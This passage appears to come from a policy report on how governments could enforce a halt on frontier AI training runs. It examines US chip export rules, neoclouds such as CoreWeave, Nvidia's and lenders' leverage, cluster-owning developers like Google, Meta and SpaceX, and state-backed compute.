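The bureau's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau argues that it has restricted hardware and not a service. It has long controlled what foreigners may use American chips for, and it calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls". On this view, a data centre that rents its chips to a forbidden customer has changed the chips' use, so the bureau may require a licence as it would for a sale.

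The argument against this is that the chips stay where they are and the customer receives only the results of a computation. The bureau had taken that position in its earlier guidance. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access to controlled technology through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that the bureau thought it needed a new law, and considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

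Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. According to HeadTopics, the Senate had still not voted on it in late November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bureau's claim that the 2023 rule always covered main remote users may be the easiest to challenge. The bureau tells companies that broke that rule to report themselves, but Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about earlier arrangements "contestable". A company that relied on the published guidance would have a good argument that it had no fair warning. The claim that a change of use counts as a transfer looks stronger, because it concerns what an owner does with controlled hardware after the rule took effect.

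The legal doubt has made little practical difference so far, because Nvidia and the banks changed their plans without waiting for a court to rule. For Nvidia, the possible penalties for an illegal shipment probably outweighed the revenue lost during a delay, and a bank would not want to lend against chips that a borrower might be unable to obtain or rent out. A data centre that already has its chips and a long contract with ByteDance has more reason to sue.

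### What a halt could take from the rule

The rule gives the US government influence over chip owners that an order to the five hyperscalers would not cover. Hundreds of thousands of chips may belong to small companies in countries where the US cannot enforce an order directly. But those companies need Nvidia's next generation of chips to stay in business, and the US government can threaten to withhold them. An equivalent rule for a halt could deny new chips to any foreign data centre that hosted a training run above a set size.

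That threat would be weak against an owner that didn't expect to buy more American chips. Such an owner might have smuggled its existing chips, or it might plan to switch to Chinese ones or need only one more training run. Even a cooperative owner has 90 days to comply under the current rule, which is as long as the whole training run in the earlier example. A developer that started such a run on 19 November could finish it before the deadline. A halt would need a much shorter deadline or an immediate ban on starting new runs.

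The rule's drafting is more useful as a model for a halt than its timetable. Its treatment of linked data centres is one way to deal with a developer that divides its training run. The rule also applies a presumption against a data centre that withholds information. A law on training could presume that any large cluster was training a model unless its operator showed otherwise, so the regulator would not have to prove it. The rule also lets the bureau tell a particular company, by letter, that it needs a licence for specified goods or customers. A government that discovered a run at a foreign data centre could use a similar power to stop deliveries there without writing a new rule.

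The rule may also change data-centre contracts. Katten advises operators to forbid use by restricted companies and to reserve the right to inspect, suspend and terminate. If operators follow that advice, more of them will be able to suspend a tenant quickly, as Amazon did with Parler. The new terms would be useful in a halt only if they covered training runs as well as the tenant's ownership.

The largest difference is that the rule selects companies by their headquarters and parent, while a halt would have to select by activity. A provider can check a company's headquarters and parent in records before it signs a contract, and they seldom change. But a developer can switch chips from inference to training without telling anyone. A provider can comply with the current rule without knowing which one a customer is doing, because a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence for both.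 A halt that used the same method would stop inference too.

Only the recommender exception requires the provider to know what its tenant is doing, and finding that out would be hard. ByteDance recommends videos but also develops AI models, so the exporter would have to establish that ByteDance used a particular group of machines only for recommendations. It would probably rely on ByteDance's own description and perhaps some measurements by the data centre. The exporter must report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made, but a customer could still change the software the next day.

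The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was closer to a halt in one respect, because its controls on weights depended on the kind of model. But they would have restricted where a finished model could go without stopping anyone from training it.

An American halt would also have to apply to American companies at home. Export law gave the government a way to regulate a data centre in Malaysia, but it gives no comparable power over OpenAI's training site in Texas, because the chips there never leave the country.

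## Neoclouds: CoreWeave and the terms set by Nvidia

A neocloud does little except rent out AI chips, usually to a small number of large customers. The biggest, CoreWeave of New Jersey, had revenue of $16 million in 2022, according to Fortune (2025), and expects about $13 billion in 2026. An order to the five hyperscalers would not cover neoclouds, so their growth seems to make a halt harder to enforce. But neoclouds depend heavily on Nvidia, lenders and the hyperscalers, all of which can put pressure on them.

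### How CoreWeave pays for its chips

CoreWeave mostly borrows money to buy chips that it has already promised to a customer. The process runs roughly as follows.

1. A customer signs a contract for several years and commits to a certain amount of capacity.
2. CoreWeave arranges a "delayed draw term loan" against that contract. The lenders promise a total sum, and CoreWeave draws it in stages as it buys equipment.
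3. CoreWeave leases space in a data centre and installs the chips.
4. The customer's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loan.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts in November 2026 that loans tied to particular contracts would pay for most of the equipment the company still had to buy for its signed customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity*. One such loan, for $8.5 billion, is non-recourse, so if CoreWeave fails to repay it, the lenders can claim only the assets pledged for it.

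CoreWeave leases most of the buildings it uses. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter shows about $10 billion of operating lease liabilities and $36.4 billion of property and equipment. At a typical site, therefore, a landlord owns the building, CoreWeave owns the chips, a lender has a claim on the chips, and an AI developer or hyperscaler uses them.

The latest figures in this table come mainly from CoreWeave's (2026) third-quarter results, published on 10 November. The debt figure comes from International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026).

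| | Earlier | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power in use | 850 megawatts (end of 2025) | Over 1,700 megawatts |
| Power under contract | About 3,700 megawatts (June 2026) | Over 4,600 megawatts |
| Signed business not yet billed | $104 billion (June 2026) | $132.5 billion |
| Debt | $21.4 billion (end of 2025) | $46.9 billion |
| Interest for the quarter | $310 million (a year before) | $846 million |
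| Operating income for the quarter | $52 million (a year before) | $207 million |

Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Bakshi Finance's *CoreWeave, Inc* (2026), citing the annual report, gives a figure of 67% for 2025. CoreWeave may have become less dependent on Microsoft since then. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta signed a $21 billion agreement and Anthropic became a customer, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). CoreWeave says nine of the ten leading model developers use its cloud.

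### Which neoclouds could host a frontier run

CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* counts 43 data centres, which makes the average site about 20 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave held 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 20,000 per site. The earlier example of a frontier run needed 160,000 in one place, eight times the average. But CoreWeave's sites differ in size, and its power in use has since doubled. If the ratio of chips to power has stayed the same, CoreWeave now runs about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and a single 160-megawatt site would be enough for that run.

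Several other neoclouds are building or have sold capacity on that scale. The plans for Firmus and Sharon AI come from NDTV Profit's *Explained*. The last column assumes their chips are about as fast as Nvidia's B200, which is 2.3 times as fast as an H100.

| Neocloud | Evidence of its size | Enough for 160,000 H100-equivalents? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmus | 170,000 Nvidia chips planned for one campus in Batam, Indonesia, in 2027–28 | Yes, more than twice over |
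| Sharon AI | Over 62,000 Nvidia chips expected by mid-2027 | Nearly, at about 140,000 |
| Nscale | Contract with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion | Probably, if enough of the machines share a site |
| Lambda | Contract with Anthropic worth about $41.3 billion | Probably, on the same condition |

The two Anthropic contracts are each worth about five times the $8 billion cost of a site for the example, though their prices also include electricity, staff, interest and profit. Most of this capacity did not exist in November 2026, so CoreWeave was still the most important neocloud for a halt.

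### Whether neoclouds weaken a halt

Every neocloud of this size is another company that must carry out the order at the same time as the others, and some may do it badly. By mid-July 2026 Nvidia had introduced tougher checks on its customers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Its staff visited data centres, examined contracts and interviewed the people using the chips. More than half of the existing customers failed the first review, and most of those were neoclouds, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigió que más de la mitad de sus ventas de nube* (2026). They could reapply once they had fixed the problems, so some may have failed because of paperwork.

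CoreWeave's quarterly report also mentions "material weaknesses" in its internal control over financial reporting. These could matter to a regulator, which would rely partly on billing records to estimate how much computing a customer had done. The company's logs of who used which chips may still be reliable.

Neoclouds also operate in many countries. CoreWeave has more than 1,300 megawatts under contract outside the United States, over a quarter of its total, including in India, Indonesia and Spain. The US government could give CoreWeave an order because it is an American company, but a customer abroad might go to a local court, as Nayara Energy did when Microsoft suspended its services. Washington would probably have to use export rules and the supply of chips to enforce a halt at Firmus's Indonesian campus.

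However, much neocloud capacity passes through companies that a halt order would already reach. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Microsoft rents machines from neoclouds and then rents them out to its own customers. If Microsoft used two-thirds of CoreWeave's chips at the end of 2025, in line with its share of CoreWeave's revenue, adding those chips to the ones the hyperscalers own would raise the hyperscalers' share of world compute from 71% to about 74%. This estimate is rough because a year's revenue doesn't show who was using the chips in December.

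When Microsoft rents machines from CoreWeave and re-rents them to others, it is better to send the order to Microsoft. CoreWeave may know only that Microsoft is its customer, and cutting Microsoft off would also cut off everyone re-renting those machines, whereas Microsoft could suspend a single account. When a developer such as OpenAI rents directly from CoreWeave, the government can send the order to the developer as well as to CoreWeave.

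CoreWeave also has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the US government. It is working with the defence contractor Leidos on cloud services for national security, and it has won work for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It manages its machines with its own software, so it should be able to suspend a tenant as quickly as a hyperscaler.

The hyperscalers' share of ownership rose from 63% to 71% during 2024 and 2025, so neoclouds had not yet made the market less concentrated. Nvidia's later sales suggest this could change. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to hyperscale customers, 71% more than a year earlier. Sales to AI clouds, industry and other enterprises nearly tripled to $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). These growth rates imply that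 the hyperscale share of Nvidia's data-centre sales fell from about 69% to 56% in a year. Nvidia's hyperscale category may include more than Epoch AI's five companies, and the sales figures exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Neoclouds look like a manageable problem for a halt inside the United States. Perhaps half a dozen more companies would need to receive orders, and most of their large customers would receive orders of their own. Neoclouds matter more abroad, where the government would depend on Nvidia's influence over them as their chip supplier.

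### Nvidia's AI Compute Partnership

Neoclouds that serve young companies can't offer lenders a long contract with a customer like Microsoft. In July 2026 Nvidia announced a programme to help such neoclouds borrow, with Sharon AI and Firmus among the first partners. Nvidia said it wanted to give start-ups, researchers and regional companies better access to compute.

Under this programme, the AI Compute Partnership, Nvidia promises to pay for part of a new site's capacity whether or not anyone rents it, so the neocloud can show lenders a guaranteed minimum revenue. In return, Nvidia takes a share of whatever the neocloud earns above that minimum. The Wall Street Journal reported that the share was 50%, according to The Indian Express.

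Suppose the guaranteed minimum at one site is $300 million a year. If the neocloud earns $500 million, Nvidia receives half of the extra $200 million. If it earns $200 million, Nvidia pays the missing $100 million or rents the idle chips for its own work. Nvidia has also already sold the chips, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors, "We get paid twice," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*.

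By 26 July Nvidia had committed $36 billion to these agreements, which typically last six years. About a month later, the Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals. Nvidia had told some cloud companies that they could rent the chips only to customers it approved, and that it preferred several small tenants to one large one. Some replied that they should choose their own customers. Nvidia employees also told customers that the programme might attract antitrust scrutiny, since it raised the question of how far a supplier may dictate its customers' business.

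Nvidia denied having paused the programme and said it "continues to evolve due to high demand". Both accounts could be true, because the Journal described a pause in particular deals and Nvidia was describing the whole programme. In November Nvidia reported that its neocloud commitments had fallen to $32 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. The drop is consistent with a slowdown, but commitments can also shrink for other reasons, such as a neocloud finding enough tenants of its own.

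Nvidia had more success in limiting Chinese tenants. Its sales staff verbally announced the 51% rule for non-Chinese business in the summer and applied it worldwide, but only to future agreements, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, citing CNBC, reports that after the US rule of November 2026, sellers of Nvidia chips went further and refused to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies. Asian cloud companies started offering their machines to American customers, and the rental price of a B300 chip fell by about 7% in a month.

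The different outcomes suggest that a chip maker can enforce a government's rule about tenants more firmly than its own preference. A neocloud can complain to a competition authority about Nvidia's commercial terms, but it has much weaker grounds if those terms follow from export law. This inference is tentative because it rests on two episodes that journalists reconstructed largely from unnamed sources. A law requiring Nvidia to refuse chips to anyone hosting an unapproved training run would at least remove much of the antitrust risk.

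Nvidia's preference for several small tenants would have been useful in a halt. Sharon AI plans to install 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips under the programme, or roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents. If ten tenants shared them equally, each could perform about 2.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, less than a tenth of what it took to train Grok 4. Enforcing a limit on each tenant's share would not require knowing what the tenant was doing, although several tenants could still secretly work for one developer.

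All of this influence comes from what the neocloud still wants from Nvidia, such as the next generation of chips or a guarantee for its next loan. Nothing in the reports suggests that Nvidia can remove a tenant from machines it has already sold. Nvidia owns close to 13% of CoreWeave, according to Fortune (2026), which may give it a hearing but not control. To stop a 90-day run in progress, the government would still need CoreWeave, its landlord or the developer to act.

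Nvidia would also lose money in a long halt. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for an Ohio campus where OpenAI has leased nine buildings for 20 years. Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI could not. The guarantees take effect as each building is finished, starting in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, and the buildings are to hold only Nvidia equipment, with some exceptions. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank for firms that expand the market for its chips. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by November 2026. It would still have good reason to oppose an order that stopped its customers from growing.

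### Lenders as a point of control

Lenders influence who uses the chips because they decide which contracts to finance. When the November rule came out, several held back loans to data centres with Chinese tenants. In a halt, they could require every borrower to ban unapproved training, allow inspections and keep the right to suspend a tenant. Lenders also keep some power after signing a delayed draw loan, since they can usually withhold the remaining money from a borrower that breaks the terms.

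Banks are used to refusing business on a government's instructions, and a few large ones take part in many of these loans. But lenders have no access to the machines, and declaring a default takes far longer than closing an account. They are therefore better able to prevent the next cluster than to stop a training run on an existing one. Their influence over CoreWeave may also be weakening, because the company expects about $9 billion in deposits and advance payments from customers over three months, which reduces the amount it has to borrow.

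Lenders want the tenant to keep paying, so they would probably resist a halt that threatened the contract behind their loan. CoreWeave can count its signed contracts as future revenue only if it makes the machines available. So, as with Amazon and Anthropic, an order forbidding the developer to train would be safer for CoreWeave than an order requiring CoreWeave to withhold its chips.

### What would happen to the chips if a neocloud failed

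CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026, when its interest bill was four times its operating income. It had about $4.1 billion in cash and expected to pay about $1.1 billion in interest in the fourth quarter. Its shares fell 42% in the month before the results, then rose almost 20% in one morning. Finance chief Nitin Agrawal ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

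Demand was very strong, however. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, and Intrator said qualified demand was ten times the capacity available through 2027. The short seller Jim Chanos put the company's pre-tax return on invested capital at 2% to 3%. CoreWeave didn't appear close to failing in November, but it could have absorbed only a small fall in revenue.

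Such a fall could start with a customer that can't pay. In an annual report quoted in *Primary documents*, CoreWeave warned that young or privately held customers may be more likely to become insolvent, and named OpenAI as one such customer. A halt of several years could leave developers unable to pay for all the capacity they had ordered, even if it still allowed inference.

If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its chips would probably keep running while a court supervised its debts. American bankruptcy law generally protects a company from its creditors but still lets the government enforce regulations against it, so a halt order should continue to apply. Enforcement would be harder afterwards, because different lenders have claims on different clusters and an official might have to find out which of them controlled a particular group of machines at the time.

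The failure's effect on concentration would depend on who bought CoreWeave's assets. If one hyperscaler had bought everything CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025, the five companies' share of world compute would have risen from 71% to about 75%. OpenAI or Anthropic might instead buy the clusters they were renting, and then no outside company could cut off their access to those clusters. A hurried sale could scatter chips among small buyers who previously couldn't afford them, which is the kind of spread Barnett wants to prevent.

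### Competition policy and enforcement

People who want a less concentrated AI industry welcome neoclouds because they give customers an alternative to the large cloud companies. Anthropic has told investors that its main suppliers are also its competitors, and a start-up has even less power to bargain with them. More suppliers should bring lower prices and better terms. They also make it harder for a few companies to decide who may do AI research, or to use their size to resist regulation, which is the AI Now Institute's main worry. But every new supplier also gives a developer under a halt another place to resume its training run.

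One case for dispersed control comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found that several overlapping authorities can look after a shared resource effectively. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies this finding to AI, along with her principles of monitoring, penalties that grow with the offence, and local bodies nested inside larger ones. Neoclouds could follow this pattern by monitoring their own tenants and comparing records through an industry body, with the state stepping in for serious breaches.

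The analogy is weakest on motives. Fishermen who overfish eventually lose their own catch, so they have a reason to watch one another. A neocloud that secretly hosted a forbidden run would keep the revenue, while any harm from the model would fall mostly on other people. The resource users Ostrom studied could also change their own rules, and neoclouds with that right would probably vote for a looser halt. One completed training run could defeat a halt, whereas a fishery can survive some poaching.

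Neoclouds may still be more trustworthy than hyperscalers in one respect. Heim and colleagues worried about providers that are also developers. Google would have to report on its own training, whereas CoreWeave's business is renting out machines. But CoreWeave would put much of that business at risk by offending a customer that brings in two-thirds of its revenue.

A law could ease some of the conflict by setting a size threshold and requiring reporting only for clusters large enough for a frontier run. Start-ups rarely need 100,000 connected chips, so small neoclouds could compete without the compliance costs that worried Heim and colleagues. But the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved, and at the fast end of Barnett's range it would cover clusters of a few thousand chips within a year.

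Neoclouds also do less for competition than their number suggests, because most of them buy from Nvidia. Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, thinks Nvidia supports neoclouds because, unlike Google and Amazon, they won't design competing chips. Customers can choose among more cloud providers, but Nvidia still controls the hardware. If a competition authority forced Nvidia to supply every neocloud on equal terms, Nvidia would lose the informal power it has used against neoclouds' Chinese customers. A government that wanted to use that power in a halt would then have to write it into a law, which neoclouds could at least challenge in court.

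## Developers that own their clusters: Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google, Meta and SpaceX train frontier models mostly on machines they own. No outside company bills them for training on those machines, keeps a separate record of it or can stop it by closing an account. To halt one of these training runs, a government would have to order the developer itself to stop, and then find a way to check that it had.

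The list of companies that own their machines can also change quickly. During 2026, SpaceX rented out much of the compute it had built for its own models, while Anthropic and OpenAI arranged to lease buildings or chips directly.

### How much compute Google and Meta keep for themselves

According to Epoch AI, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta owned about 2.3 million. Together they held half of the five hyperscalers' compute. Excluding the half of Google's compute that goes to its cloud business, the two companies kept about 4.8 million H100-equivalents for themselves, a third of the hyperscalers' compute and nearly a quarter of the world's. The true figure is probably a little higher, because Google counts Gemini services for business customers as part of its cloud.

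For that third, concentration means a government has fewer companies to deal with, but no independent company to enforce the order. Amazon can refuse to serve Anthropic, whereas Google's data-centre staff and AI researchers answer to the same management. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models, though Epoch AI considers their laboratories much less advanced than Google's and Meta's.

### Stopping a run without an outside provider

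Google presumably records which teams use which machines, since it has to divide scarce chips among them. Heim and colleagues wanted developers that own their clusters to report as if they were cloud providers. These reports would contain much the same information as Amazon's reports on Anthropic, but there would be no second company's records to check them against.

An owner can also reassign chips without anyone outside noticing. Assuming chips took one quarter to go from sale to use, Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million of them. The other 2.4 million were spread over many sites and busy with other work, so Google couldn't have put them all into one training run. But the 160,000 chips in the earlier example of a frontier run are only 7% of that remainder. Moving that many to DeepMind would not change any invoice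 or contract.

Meta's recommendation systems make checking even harder. The systems that choose posts and advertisements are now large transformers, the same kind of network that underlies language models, and from outside the building, training them could look much like pre-training a language model. According to outside estimates cited by Epoch AI, Meta split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommendations in mid-2025, before it shifted its priorities towards frontier AI.

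A halt would therefore need a rule on recommendation models above the size threshold. If the rule exempted them, an inspector would have to examine code or data to confirm that Meta was actually training a recommendation model. If the rule included them, the halt could damage Meta's advertising business, and Meta would have a stronger reason to fight it. Meta credits AI with much of that business's recent growth.

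Some other companies would still play a smaller part in enforcement. Nvidia could refuse to sell its next chips to Meta or SpaceX, and an electricity supplier could cut power to a site that has no generators of its own. Outside investors own part of some of SpaceX's data centres and will own part of Hyperion, a data centre Meta is building. These investors could probably give a regulator financial records, but they are unlikely to know what the machines are computing.

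These developers also use other companies' hardware. Meta rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Google rents from SpaceX. An order that covered only Google's own data centres would leave it free to train in SpaceX's, so the order would have to cover every machine the developer uses.

### How Colossus went from training Grok to serving Claude

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. It assembled the first 100,000 Nvidia chips in about 122 days and had about 200,000 within months, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). At the time, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026.

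SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models across Colossus 1 and two newer campuses. According to 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, it dropped the plan because the other campuses are more than 10 miles away and ageing network equipment worsened the delays between sites. Colossus 1 also mixes several generations of chips, and in a synchronised training run the fastest chips have to wait for the slowest. SpaceX decided that renting the site out was worth more than fixing these problems.

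Colossus used less than half of its computing capacity in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, citing the New York Times. In August 2026 Musk temporarily renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete".

Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1. By June the agreement covered about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and its newer neighbour, Colossus 2, according to SpaceX's final prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Google and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, also became tenants (on Reflection, Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

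| SpaceX's tenant | Monthly price | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion under the June terms; about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, expected in December 2026 | Into 2029 |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | Through 2029 |

Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to raise usage limits for Claude's customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. A site that xAI had built to train Grok thus went to mainly serving another company's model, as capacity ramped up during May and June. By July, a regulator relying on a list of training sites from April would have had the wrong user for Colossus 1, and probably the wrong use. The regulator still couldn't take the site off the list, because its chips can train models.

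The rental made Colossus 1 somewhat easier to control, because SpaceX could now stop Anthropic's work there and report on it to the government independently. But SpaceX also competes with Anthropic. It was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in May, according to the filing quoted by Willison, and it told investors that it had kept enough capacity for its own models. The government could trust SpaceX's reports on Anthropic more than its reports on itself. SpaceX and its tenant share the Colossus 2 site, so cutting the power there would stop both companies' work.

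SpaceX also made sure it could take the machines back. Musk described the original agreement as a 180-day lease and wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's" (quoted in CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*). SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. An order that stopped only Anthropic might therefore free chips for SpaceX's own model, Grok.

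According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity in place by the end of September, more than five times the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year. There is no public figure for how much of this capacity SpaceX uses itself.

### Whether Anthropic gave chips back in November

The headline of a newsletter by Parekh (2026), published in *AI* on 30 November, "Anthropic hands back chips", overstates the evidence. On 11 November an account on X posted a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts, according to which the SpaceX agreement would not run beyond the middle of 2027. Neither company confirmed this, and Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) found no report of a cancellation notice.

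Two weeks later the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips after mid-2027. SpaceX had begun offering the chips to others at about $5 per chip per hour, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*. Anthropic and SpaceX had not confirmed this either.

The contract terms also make it unlikely that Anthropic had returned any capacity by then. Neither side could give notice before January 2027, so notice could not end the first agreement before April, though the companies could agree on an earlier date. The amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 10 November kept the same terms. Musk said on 18 November that Anthropic was highly likely to keep renting and had talked of wanting another 10 gigawatts, but he has an obvious interest in making demand look strong. The most plausible reading is that Anthropic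 may give up part of its capacity in 2027, and that SpaceX is already looking for the next tenant.

That would matter for a halt even though 50,000 chips are a small part of SpaceX's total. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so on the earlier assumptions the cluster could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is above the former US reporting threshold and about a third of what it took to train Grok 4. At $5 per chip per hour, a new tenant would pay about $540 million for the 90 days. Many companies and governments could afford that, and an enforcer would depend on SpaceX to identify the tenant.

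### Anthropic and OpenAI move towards ownership

Anthropic has been moving in the opposite direction from SpaceX. Epoch AI counted Anthropic's $21 billion order of TPUs as chips the company would own, but the prospectus describes the Broadcom TPUs as leased. Those leases make up a fifth of Tom's Hardware's total for Anthropic's named deals. Public documents don't make clear whether the $21 billion order became part of those leases.

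The arrangements in the table come from Banker.bg's *Anthropic ще инвестира 50 млрд. долара в нови AI центрове в САЩ* (2025), Cape Fear Advisors, a Macquarie press release (2026), and UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarizes a Fortune report.

| Announced or filed | What Anthropic arranged | Who owns it | In use from |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $50 billion of data centres with the British company Fluidstack, in Texas, New York and elsewhere | Not stated | 2026, in stages |
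| July 2026 | A 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky | TeraWulf | 2027 and 2028 |
| August 2026 | Theseus Infrastructure, which will build data centres and lease them to Anthropic | Funds managed by Macquarie, with the Singaporean investor GIC | Not stated |
| October 2026 | Leases on $63 billion of Broadcom chips and network equipment | A new company financed by Blackstone and three banks | 2027 |

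By June, Anthropic had also signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease US data centres with over 1 gigawatt of capacity, which it would manage itself, according to CNA's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google*. These agreements may overlap with the Kentucky lease. For comparison, OpenAI put Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts in its memo to investors.

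Cost is one reason for the change. A "powered shell", a building with electricity but no computers, rents for about $2 million per megawatt a year, compared with about $16 million for Anthropic's recent deals with Nscale and Lambda, according to the investment research firm 22V Research (2026). The actual saving is smaller than this difference because Anthropic must pay separately for the chips in a powered shell. But the saving still gives developers a reason to lease directly, whether or not they fear a halt.

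Anthropic does not legally own the chips it leases, but their owner could do little to help stop a training run. The company that buys the Broadcom equipment exists to finance it, and probably has no staff at the sites and no access to the software. The site operator could only cut off the whole building, which would stop inference too. A government that wanted to keep inference running would therefore have to treat these machines as if Anthropic owned them.

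The leases also mean that more companies would lose money in a long halt. If Anthropic stopped paying for the $63 billion of equipment, Broadcom would have to cover up to about $43 billion of the lenders' losses. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA pointed out that TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them.

OpenAI's largest known step of this kind is the Ohio campus. Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion is meant to help OpenAI lease it, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI would then lease the buildings directly instead of renting machines from a cloud company that leased them. It is less clear who will own the chips inside. The campus would make little difference to a halt before 2028, since no building is due to be finished before then.

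Both companies still rent nearly all the compute they use. Anthropic's position could change sooner, since some of its leased TPUs came into use in 2026 and many more are due in 2027.

### Whether ownership makes a halt harder

When a developer owns its cluster, enforcement mainly loses a second company that could report secret training. If Anthropic trained secretly at an Amazon site, Amazon would have to miss it or help conceal it, whereas Google could conceal training at its own site without another company's help. Amazon is hardly neutral, given what it earns from Anthropic, but concealment is riskier when it involves two companies. Secrecy would still be difficult within a single company, because a frontier run occupies many engineers and any of them might report it.

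In other respects, a halt is easier to enforce against a developer that owns its clusters. The government can send it one order instead of having to reach several providers at the same time. The developer also has no supplier to sue for breaking a contract by withholding machines. At a site abroad that only Google uses, no local customer could go to court as Nayara Energy did, although the local government might object.

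The sites are also large and hard to hide. One SpaceX data centre in Southaven, Mississippi, has "Macrohard" painted on its roof in letters legible from the air. Google, Meta and SpaceX are American companies, and a developer can't move a site of this size abroad in the middle of a 90-day run. But it could build another. At the speed xAI managed in Memphis, a new cluster of 100,000 chips would take four months, which is longer than the training run but less time than most legislation takes.

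A developer's ownership of its cluster matters more the longer a halt has to last. For a few weeks, a government could probably rely on orders to Google, Meta and SpaceX, heavy penalties and a few inspectors at the largest sites. Over several years, each company would have many chances to quietly move chips from advertising or cloud work into training, so the government would need its own meters on the power supply and the network, and inspectors with the right to see what the machines were running.

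It would also have to word the order so that a change of ownership didn't leave a gap in responsibility. The order could make each developer responsible for every machine it uses, and make whoever operates a site above a certain size responsible for that site. SpaceX would then have been responsible for Colossus 1 both before and after May 2026, and Anthropic would have become responsible for its own work there on the day it started using the site.

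## State-backed compute in the Gulf, Europe and China

Google, Meta and SpaceX are American companies that own their clusters and have most of their machines in the United States. But when a foreign state pays for a cluster or directs its use, a halt ordered in Washington may need that state's consent. Governments call such projects "sovereign AI", and Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* predicts more than $100 billion in new commitments to them in 2026.

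State-backed compute covers very different arrangements. For example, a data centre in Abu Dhabi can have American managers and use American chips. Its location gives the Emirati government some leverage over it, and its managers and chips give the US government some as well.

### Three meanings of sovereign compute

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, was the first public map of where AI chips in the cloud are. It covered every cloud region that six large providers, three American and three Chinese, offered in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres near one city. Of the 187 regions, 101 offered the graphics chips that AI uses. Only 17 countries, the "Compute North", had the two types then most useful for training, Nvidia's A100 and H100. Another 13, the "Compute South", had only an older chip better suited to inference. The rest of the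 world was a "Compute Desert". It included the UAE, which had three cloud regions but no graphics chips for AI in any of them.

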